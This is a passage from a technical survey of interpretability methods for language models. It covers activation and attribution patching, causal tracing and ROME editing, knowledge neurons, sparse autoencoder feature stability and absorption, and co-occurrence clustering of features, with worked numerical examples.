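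In some experiments, the choice of replacement value makes little difference. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large models and got similar results with zeros, averages and patched values. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues in which a circuit's score changed with the ablation method. A result about a part's importance is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states what replaced the part.

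The measurement itself is a subtraction. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching a component n as

I(n) = m(original input, with n taken from the other input) − m(original input)

where m is a number that summarises the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Warsaw". If "Paris" leads by 6 in the normal run and by 1 after the patch, the effect is −5.

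Patching also works in the opposite direction. A researcher can put activity from the Poland run into the France run to see whether the answer breaks, or put activity from the France run into the Poland run to see whether "Paris" comes back. The first tests whether a component is necessary, and the second whether it is sufficient, given everything else in that run. If two heads each deliver the country's name and either alone is enough, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring one brings back the answer. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one ruins the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore mistake a head that matters for an irrelevant one.

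### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

estimated effect = (activation on the other input − activation on the original input) × gradient of m

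The gradient is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes very slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every component. The estimate therefore takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for the France sentence and 1 for the Poland sentence, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimated effect of patching the neuron is then (1 − 3) × 0.4 = −0.8, so the lead of "Paris" would shrink by an estimated 0.8. If the neuron's output were 3 in both sentences, the estimate would be zero whatever the gradient.

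The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate between the two activations, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between "France" and one other word, and m is 5 times the weight on "France". A matching score s gives "France" a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.98 when s = 4. Patching s to 0 lowers the weight to 0.5, so the true effect on m is −2.41. But at s = 4 the weight is close to its maximum and barely responds to small changes in s, so the gradient of m is only 0.088. The estimate is therefore −4 × 0.088 = −0.35, about a seventh of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this kind, and they correct them by recalculating the attention weights exactly and approximating only the later steps.

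How much error remains depends heavily on the model and the task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) supports the method, but its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large as those effects. In a study of π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into actions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects (r = 0.089).

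*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed check. It compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who kept only the estimated top 20 would have missed it.

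Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, and correct for it by adding a term for how the gradient itself changes. In the attention example, this moves the estimate from −0.35 to −1.03, still far from −2.41. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correction cut the error from 20% to 8% on a task about which of two people receives something, but only from 53% to 51% on recalling facts. Factual recall, the task behind most claims about where models store knowledge, had errors above 40% in all five models they tested on it.

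Kramár and colleagues still recommend attribution patching as a first filter, followed by exact patching of the highest-ranked components. This removes false alarms but misses important components that the estimate ranked too low to check. The errors may be concentrated in a few components, since *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2. It uses a handful of exact measurements to correct the rest.

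### When another part compensates

Even exact ablation can miss a component that the network uses, because the rest of the network can compensate for its removal. Suppose head A adds a = 2 to the score for "Paris", and a later component B adds whatever is missing to reach 2, so its output is max(0, 2 − a). B normally adds nothing, but when A is removed, B adds 2. The score stays the same, so A looks irrelevant even though it normally supplies the full 2.

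Here removing A has a direct effect of −2 on the score and an indirect effect, through B, of +2. A researcher can separate them by holding B at its normal value while removing A. The score then falls by 2, which is what A contributes when nothing is broken. The ordinary ablation shows that the model can reach the same score without A. Both results are correct, and they mislead only when a researcher reports one as the other.

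Partial compensation can also make attribution patching inaccurate. Suppose the direct effect is −2.0 and the indirect effect is +1.8, for a true total of −0.2. If the method overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it gets +1.98, and the total shrinks to −0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this error by repeating the calculation with a different layer's gradient switched off each time, so that the two effects no longer cancel in every version.

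Redundant components, like the six "an" neurons in Llama, are a simpler case because they all do the same job and none of them reacts when another is removed. In either case, a researcher has to remove several components together to see what they do, and with thousands of components there are far too many combinations to test them all.

### Circuits and faithfulness

In circuit analysis, researchers look for the smallest part of the network that can still perform a task when they ablate everything else. This part, called a circuit, consists of components and usually the connections between them.

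Hanna and colleagues illustrate the test with subject-verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They run the model on "The key on the cabinet" and save its activations. Then they run it on the plural version, but replace the activations outside the proposed circuit with the saved ones. If the gap between "are" and "is" stays about as large as in the unaltered model, the circuit is faithful. They say that circuits generally make up no more than 5% of a model.

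A common score puts the result on a scale from the fully corrupted model to the intact one:

faithfulness = (m of circuit − m of corrupted model) / (m of full model − m of corrupted model)

If "are" leads by 5 in the full model, trails by 3 in the corrupted one, and leads by 4.2 with only the circuit intact, the score is 7.2/8 = 0.9.

A score near 1 doesn't guarantee that the circuit is complete. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes, citing Miller and colleagues, that circuits can recover more than the full model's preference for the right answer. This can happen when the parts outside the circuit reduce that preference. A circuit could also leave out a helpful part and a harmful part of equal strength and still score 1.

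Faithfulness also tests only whether the circuit is sufficient. To show that the model needs the circuit, a researcher has to ablate it and leave the rest of the model intact. If a second route through the network can do the same job, the model will perform well with only the circuit and also without it.

### Stored: from activity to weights

Everything so far concerns activity during a particular run. Claims about storage concern the weights, which hold a fact even when the model isn't using it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made the best-known attempt to infer where facts are stored from activity during a run.

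Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives that answer. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state from the clean run, at one layer and one word, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" is recovered. This is activation patching used to restore an answer, with noise in place of a second sentence.

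They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring the output of the MLP layers at that position brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

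To test this, they tried to rewrite facts in one middle layer. They treat the layer's output matrix W as a memory in which a vector k standing for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector v of facts about it (the value), so that Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, ROME, finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes W so that the key for the Space Needle retrieves v*:

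W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The vector Λ is the scaled difference between the new value and the old one. Without C, and with all keys of length 1, another subject's value shifts in proportion to how much its key overlaps with k. An overlap of 0.6 produces 60% of the change, and a key at right angles to k produces none. Meng and colleagues estimate the matrix C from Wikipedia text and use it to steer the update away from directions that are common among other keys.

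ROME made the model give the new answer for 99.8% of facts on a standard test. But ordinary retraining of one layer achieved 99.6%, so getting a new answer into a model isn't hard in itself. ROME's advantage was on a harder set of false facts, where it was better at carrying the change over to other wordings without changing answers about other subjects.

A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the old fact was stored there. In the same way, a note stuck to page 40 of a guidebook can correct a mistake printed on page 12.

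Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a more fine-grained claim, about individual neurons. They studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They raised each MLP neuron's output from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, added up the gradients along the way, and multiplied the total by the normal value. This is close to attribution patching with zero as the other input, but following the gradient in steps makes it less vulnerable to flat regions. They kept only the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact.

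The method identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling the activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none.

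These neurons clearly influence the answer. The figure of about four per fact partly reflects the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. Zeroing the neurons removes only 29% of the answer's probability, so most of what produces the answer must lie elsewhere or keep working without them. This evidence doesn't establish that BERT stores the fact in these neurons.

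### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on 652 facts that the open model GPT-J got right. They traced each fact, used ROME to overwrite it at each of nine layers, and compared the results.

The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. Across all layers, the choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

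ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. That maximum came from an artificial task that, like tracing, involved adding noise to the subject. The experiments covered two older models and short English prompts, so tracing could still predict editing success better with other models or prompts.

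Their explanation is that information builds up gradually over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, that any of the middle MLP layers could equally well hold a given fact. On that view, the failure to predict the best layer weakens their account less than it first seems to. But the failure does mean that a successful edit is not independent evidence of where a fact was originally stored.

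Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there than at other words. But they reject the inference that if information passes through a place, that is the best place to change it.

Later work has mostly supported these findings, with exceptions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up studies found the same weak correlation in further models, and it uses gradients to choose layers instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with edit success in two models that generate text by filling in blanks. In LLaDA, the two measures rose and fell together across layers (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working beyond the layers with strong tracing effects. Three localisation methods agreed with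 one another in both models, so faulty tracing is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream.

Tracing results may also be less stable than they seemed from the early averages. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three wordings. The result was layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but the wording probably affects when the model retrieves the fact. It seems unlikely that the model keeps a separate copy for each wording.

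Where knowledge is located also seems to depend on its form. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while individual instances of the same rules had theirs in layers 13 to 15. Its editing method therefore changes both groups of layers. If this is right, it may be a mistake to look for a single layer that stores a rule.

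Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models, although it warns that the weights in those layers don't store facts in isolation. In Qwen3, the layer with the peak effect moved from 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. For models that handle images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% of the time in the last three layers. So tracing can be a reasonable way to choose a layer without being much better than a fixed rule.

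The same dispute arises in unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge, such as how to make weapons, from a trained model. A mistaken claim about where knowledge is stored is more serious here. Suppressing the word "Paris" in one late layer may stop the model from naming the capital of France but leave the fact intact for other questions. To show that the fact is gone, a developer would have to try many wordings and check that a little retraining on other facts doesn't bring it back.

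Precise location may not be what unlearning needs most. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied three unlearning algorithms to models that varied in how well they separated different knowledge. With all three algorithms, models with better separation lost the target knowledge with less damage to everything else. It is still unclear how well anyone can locate the right weights, and *LACUNA* (2026) offers a testbed for measuring this.

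The claims in this dispute, and in the rest of the literature on localisation, need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable here | A probe does well on new examples and clearly beats a control that fits the task | Crediting the network with what the probe learned, or assuming that the network uses whatever a probe can read |
| The network needs this activity | Performance falls when realistic values replace the activity, and falls much more than after a random change of the same size | Blaming the loss of a concept for damage that an unnatural zero caused, or dismissing a part because another one compensates |
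| This circuit is enough for the task | The behaviour survives when activity from another input replaces everything outside the circuit | Assuming that the circuit is complete, or the only route to the answer |
| These weights store the fact | Changing them removes the fact under many wordings and spares other facts, and the removal lasts through retraining on other material | Inferring storage from activation patching, or from an edit that might have worked equally well in another layer |

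## Sparse features as units of description

A probe is trained to detect a concept chosen in advance, such as France, so probes can't produce a list of everything a layer represents. A layer's neurons can be listed, but a concept may not have its own neuron. Researchers adopted the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to get a list of directions from the activations alone, without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

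An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, trained on activation vectors from one place in a model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of numbers f, and a decoder rebuilds h from that list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

σ is ReLU or a similar function, so no entry of f is negative. The list f is the sparse code, and each entry measures how active one SAE feature is. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i in activation space. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than the space has dimensions. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, where activation vectors have 768 numbers, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. In all eight,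 only about 35 to 44 features were active on an average token.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, which pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the directions to match, without making f any sparser.

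The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose a single feature is present at strength 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE gives the feature a strength of only 0.9. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of f, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error. Features that never reach the top k would not be trained, so an extra term trains them on whatever the active features failed to reconstruct. But TopK gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated the text. BatchTopK lets the number vary by fixing only the total across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU does so by learning a separate threshold for each feature.

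The method assumes that concepts are directions, that they add, and that few are present at once. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, call the first assumption the linear representation hypothesis. The third, sparsity, matters most in an SAE. With 98,304 directions in a 768-dimensional space, infinitely many combinations add up to the same vector, and the preference for using few directions selects one of them.

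### What the first dictionaries found

Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. They didn't need to think of testing for base64 beforehand. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and one of their larger dictionaries had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active, or have a language model describe those texts.

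Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) explains that such a list might let developers verify properties such as "this model will never lie". But this only works if the model has one correct list of features and the SAE finds it. The advantage of SAE features over neurons also looks smaller than it once did, since Arora and colleagues needed about as many SAE features as neurons to account for subject-verb agreement.

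### Larger dictionaries cut concepts up differently

A larger SAE dictionary adds new features, but it also changes the old ones. For example, the base64 feature split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This suggests that there is no single correct list of features. If there were one, a larger dictionary should only extend a smaller one.

Leask and colleagues separated the two effects by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. When a feature's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so it carried information the smaller SAE had missed. When the smaller SAE had 768 features and the larger had 1,536, 657 of the larger SAE's features were of this kind. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 where that feature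 was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. Adding features above the threshold tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. These features generally helped only if they replaced the similar ones already in the smaller SAE.

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features are enough to describe them, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both are present at strength 1, the merged feature lowers the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, while the reconstruction is perfect either way. The loss is therefore lower with a "blue square" feature, even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

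To see whether real SAEs contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 features. The second SAE split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts are far from a complete account. Still, Leask and colleagues have good grounds for doubting that any dictionary size yields canonical features, meaning a unique, complete list of indivisible units, though they studied two fairly small models and no very large SAEs.

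### Features with holes in them

Splitting does little harm if a researcher can see that it has happened. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a problem that is much harder to see. They looked for SAE features that track the first letter of a word, since the right answers are known. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature looked like a clean "starts with S" feature and was active on most words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short".

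As with the blue square, an SAE can make its code sparser without making the reconstruction worse. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can build the S direction into its feature for "short" and leave the general S feature off. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The "short" feature they studied had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe found for S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

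They also reproduced absorption with artificial data. When four features occurred independently, an SAE recovered them exactly. After the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. So the method can fail even when its three assumptions hold, if some concepts imply others, as many do. Sentences that mention the Eiffel Tower are also about France, so a seemingly reliable France feature could be inactive on those sentences, and a monitor that relied on it would miss them.

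Absorption turned up in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds released by other groups, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or sparser codes. None matched a plain linear probe at identifying first letters. This task may suit probes unusually well, because labels require no annotation and examples are plentiful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two approaches under harder conditions, such as few examples or unreliable labels. Probes built on SAE features did better on some datasets but offered no consistent advantage. A plain probe is therefore usually the better choice for a concept that a researcher can already name and label, and the main potential use of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

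### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 131,000 features, on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximise average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

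When SAEs with about 33,000 features were trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42% of their features. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses many features that a researcher could have understood.

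These percentages count all features equally, however little the SAE uses them. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs with different seeds on SigLIP2, a model that places images and captions in a common space. They matched the features of each pair of runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarities. The mean was 0.16 across all 4,096 features (which they call concepts), but 0.92 for the 512 most used features of each run. Those 512 accounted for about 99% of the total activity, so the runs agreed closely on nearly everything that mattered for the reconstruction. But some of the rare features were also coherent, including one for yaks and one for Valentine's Day hearts, and researchers may be interested in a rare concept.

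In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They measured each feature's repeatability as the share of the other runs that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 75%, far above Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the model and the dictionary were smaller. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

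The features that recurred were also more important. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

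How well runs agree depends heavily on the type of SAE, as these results from Gerasimov and colleagues for dictionaries of 16,384 features show:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variation in activations explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (one dictionary trained for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
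| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable type reconstructs the activations worst, so we can't choose the best description by repeatability alone. More training doesn't remove the disagreement, since about 8% of the TopK features still almost never recurred after ten billion tokens.

Even these features are not arbitrary. Two arrows at right angles are enough to describe every position on a tabletop, and the same two arrows turned by 30 degrees work equally well. Two SAEs that learned different pairs of arrows might have no features in common and still describe the same surface. Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one run covered nearly the same part of activation space as those of another. They then built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined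 to a single plane. The 80 recurred in almost every run, while the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. They don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

### SAEs on untrained networks

A convincing description of a feature does not establish that the network learned the concept described. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still yield features with plausible automatic descriptions. These transformers have learned nothing about language, but their activations carry information about the input tokens, so the SAEs may only be finding patterns in the text.

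Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of its SAE features could still score highly, but the stable features largely disappeared. In the trained GPT-2, a large set of them remained over a wide range of similarity thresholds. To check whether features reflect something the network learned, training SAEs with several seeds is therefore better than relying on descriptions alone, although it doesn't show that the network uses those features.

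### When a concept is a curve

Some disagreements between SAEs may arise because the concept isn't a single direction to begin with. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found a group of SAE features in GPT-2 that together arrange the days of the week in a circle. (The section on clusters explains why months do the same.)

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Projecting onto the Monday direction then gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so this value can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Locating a day on the circle takes at least two coordinates.

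Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" loosely to mean a curved structure of few dimensions along which a concept varies. Besides weekdays, they found curves or curved surfaces for ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value towards the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually. This suggests that the model uses these shapes to produce its answers.

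They distinguish three ways in which an SAE could represent the circle of weekdays:

- In compact capture, a few features are active for every day, and their strengths act as coordinates.
- In shattering, each day has its own feature, and no two of them are active together.
- In dilution, a larger number of features each cover a stretch of the circle, with a good deal of overlap.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and found mostly dilution. Each shape took many more features to reconstruct than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that were active for years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's short account of the same work, gives the example of temperature. One feature, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the curve, and another, for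 extreme heat, at the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone reading them separately would take them for two topics and miss the scale that connects them.

To recover a shape, a researcher has to know which features belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tested whether five measures of similarity could sort them into the right groups. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed. The two measures that worked best were how often two features are active together and how strongly they depend on each other once the remaining features are taken into account. An Ising model, a tool from physics, estimates the second. In a shattered circle, the Monday and Tuesday features are almost never active together, and their strong negative dependence in the Ising model is a sign that they belong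 to the same group.

The test on nine features was very small, but the researchers also applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

Curves may also explain why runs with different seeds learn different features. Overlapping stretches can cover a circle in many equally good ways, and each run may learn a different one. This would fit the finding that unstable features cover the same region in every run, but nobody has shown how much of the variation between runs it explains.

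### What survives a change of seed, size or method

Claims about the most heavily used features are the most reliable. Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data, from five images per text to five texts per image, and the most used features stayed much the same. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. So a dictionary can consist mainly of repeatable features with little loss in reconstruction accuracy, but building it requires training several SAEs instead of one.

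Claims about a region of activation space, or about a group of features that covers a curve, can hold across seeds even when the individual features don't. For example, it is reasonable to say that a model represents temperature on a scale, but much less safe to say that it has a feature for cold weather, because another run might divide the scale at different points.

The number of features for a concept can change with the size of the dictionary. "The model has twelve features for France" may be true of one dictionary and false of one twice its size. A missing or inactive feature is equally weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept, since a small dictionary may have no feature for it, and absorption can leave a general feature inactive while the model still represents the concept.

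Angles between features need care as well, because they depend partly on the design of the SAE. Costa and Tolooshams measure how much two features interact by multiplying the overlap of their directions by the average product of their activities:

I_ij = (d_i · d_j) × average of f_i f_j

Neighbouring weekday features with an overlap of 0.62 don't interact if they are never active together. If they are often active together, the effect of the overlap depends on the SAE's design. An SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with no bias, tends to push such features towards right angles, while one with separate encoder weights and a bias can leave them overlapping. Costa and Tolooshams saw both patterns in SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. Two concepts that often occur together, such as France and Paris, could therefore look unrelated in one SAE and close in another. A claim that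 they lie near each other is much more convincing if it holds for several types of SAE, or for directions found without an SAE.

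## Clusters: features that fire together and lie together

Researchers can sort thousands of features into clusters, groups whose members are more similar to one another than to the rest. They can measure similarity by how much the features fire together or by how close their directions are, and the resulting two sets of clusters may not match.

When a weekday circle is split into separate features, for example, those features have overlapping directions but are almost never active together. Features for dollar amounts and company names could appear together in every business report and still have directions at right angles. The definitions don't guarantee that the two kinds of clustering agree, so if they do, that is a finding about the model or the SAE.

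### Measuring co-occurrence

Li and colleagues cut text into blocks and record which features are active in each. For any two features, let a be the number of blocks in which both are active, b and c the numbers with only the first or only the second, and d the number with neither. They compared five scores built from these counts. Here are the scores for three invented pairs in 1,000 blocks:

- France is active in 100 blocks and Paris in 80, and they share 60.
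- France and chess are active in 100 blocks each, and they share 10.
- France is active in 100 blocks and the Eiffel Tower in 10, and they share all 10.

| Score | Formula | France, Paris | France, chess | France, Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Jaccard | a / (a + b + c) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dice | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
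| Overlap | a / the smaller of (a + b) and (a + c) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Phi | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.30 |

For France and Paris, phi is (60 × 880 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920), which is 52,000 / 81,388, or about 0.64.

Phi compares the overlap between two features with the overlap expected by chance. France is active in a tenth of all blocks, so if chess were unrelated to France, a tenth of the chess blocks would involve France too. That is ten blocks, the same number as in the example, so phi is 0. Simple matching gives the same pair 0.82 because it counts the 810 blocks where both features are inactive as agreement. Most features are inactive most of the time, so simple matching gives almost any two of them a high score.

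Phi can also understate the link between features with very different frequencies. Every block about the Eiffel Tower is also about France, but phi for that pair is only 0.30, the highest value their frequencies allow. The pair's overlap score is 1, the maximum, but it would also be 1 for any rare feature that happened to appear only alongside a very common one.

### The code-and-mathematics group

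For their main result, Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-2b and an SAE with about 16,000 features on the residual stream at layer 12. On average, about 41 of these features are active on each token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document, in blocks of 256, and counted a feature as active if its strength exceeded 1.

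They then applied spectral clustering, which treats the features as points in a network, links each pair with a strength equal to its co-occurrence score, and searches for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the method always returns that number, even if the data don't fall naturally into groups.

With two groups, the features split roughly in half, with one half mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three groups, the English half split into one part for dialogue and short messages and another mainly for long scientific papers. To label the groups, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and noted which group had the largest share of its features active in each block. All five scores produced a code-and-mathematics group.

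The dialogue group covers both chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, which share a form more than a subject, so "topics" would be an imprecise name for these groups. The grouping is also too coarse to show whether France lies closer to Paris than to Poland. The long blocks make this kind of result more likely, because two features count as co-occurring even if they are active 200 tokens apart. Counting only features that are active on the same token might well give different groups.

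So far, the method uses no information about directions. Li and colleagues then used directions in two tests, and phi gave the best match in both.

In the first test, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and compared the result with the co-occurrence clustering using adjusted mutual information. This measures how well a feature's group in one clustering predicts its group in the other. Unrelated clusterings score about 0 and identical ones score 1. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the mean score after shuffling the direction-based labels. In the second test, they trained a linear classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction, and tested it on the other 20%. It beat classifiers trained and tested on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

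These enormous numbers measure how confidently we can reject chance, and with 16,000 features even a weak relationship is easy to detect. The effects themselves are much more modest. In the plots Li and colleagues published in 2024, the scale for the 954-standard-deviation result is marked only from 0 to 0.06. For two groups of equal size, a score of 0.06 would mean the two clusterings agree on about 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance. The scale for other numbers of groups is marked up to 0.2, which is still much closer to unrelated than to identical.

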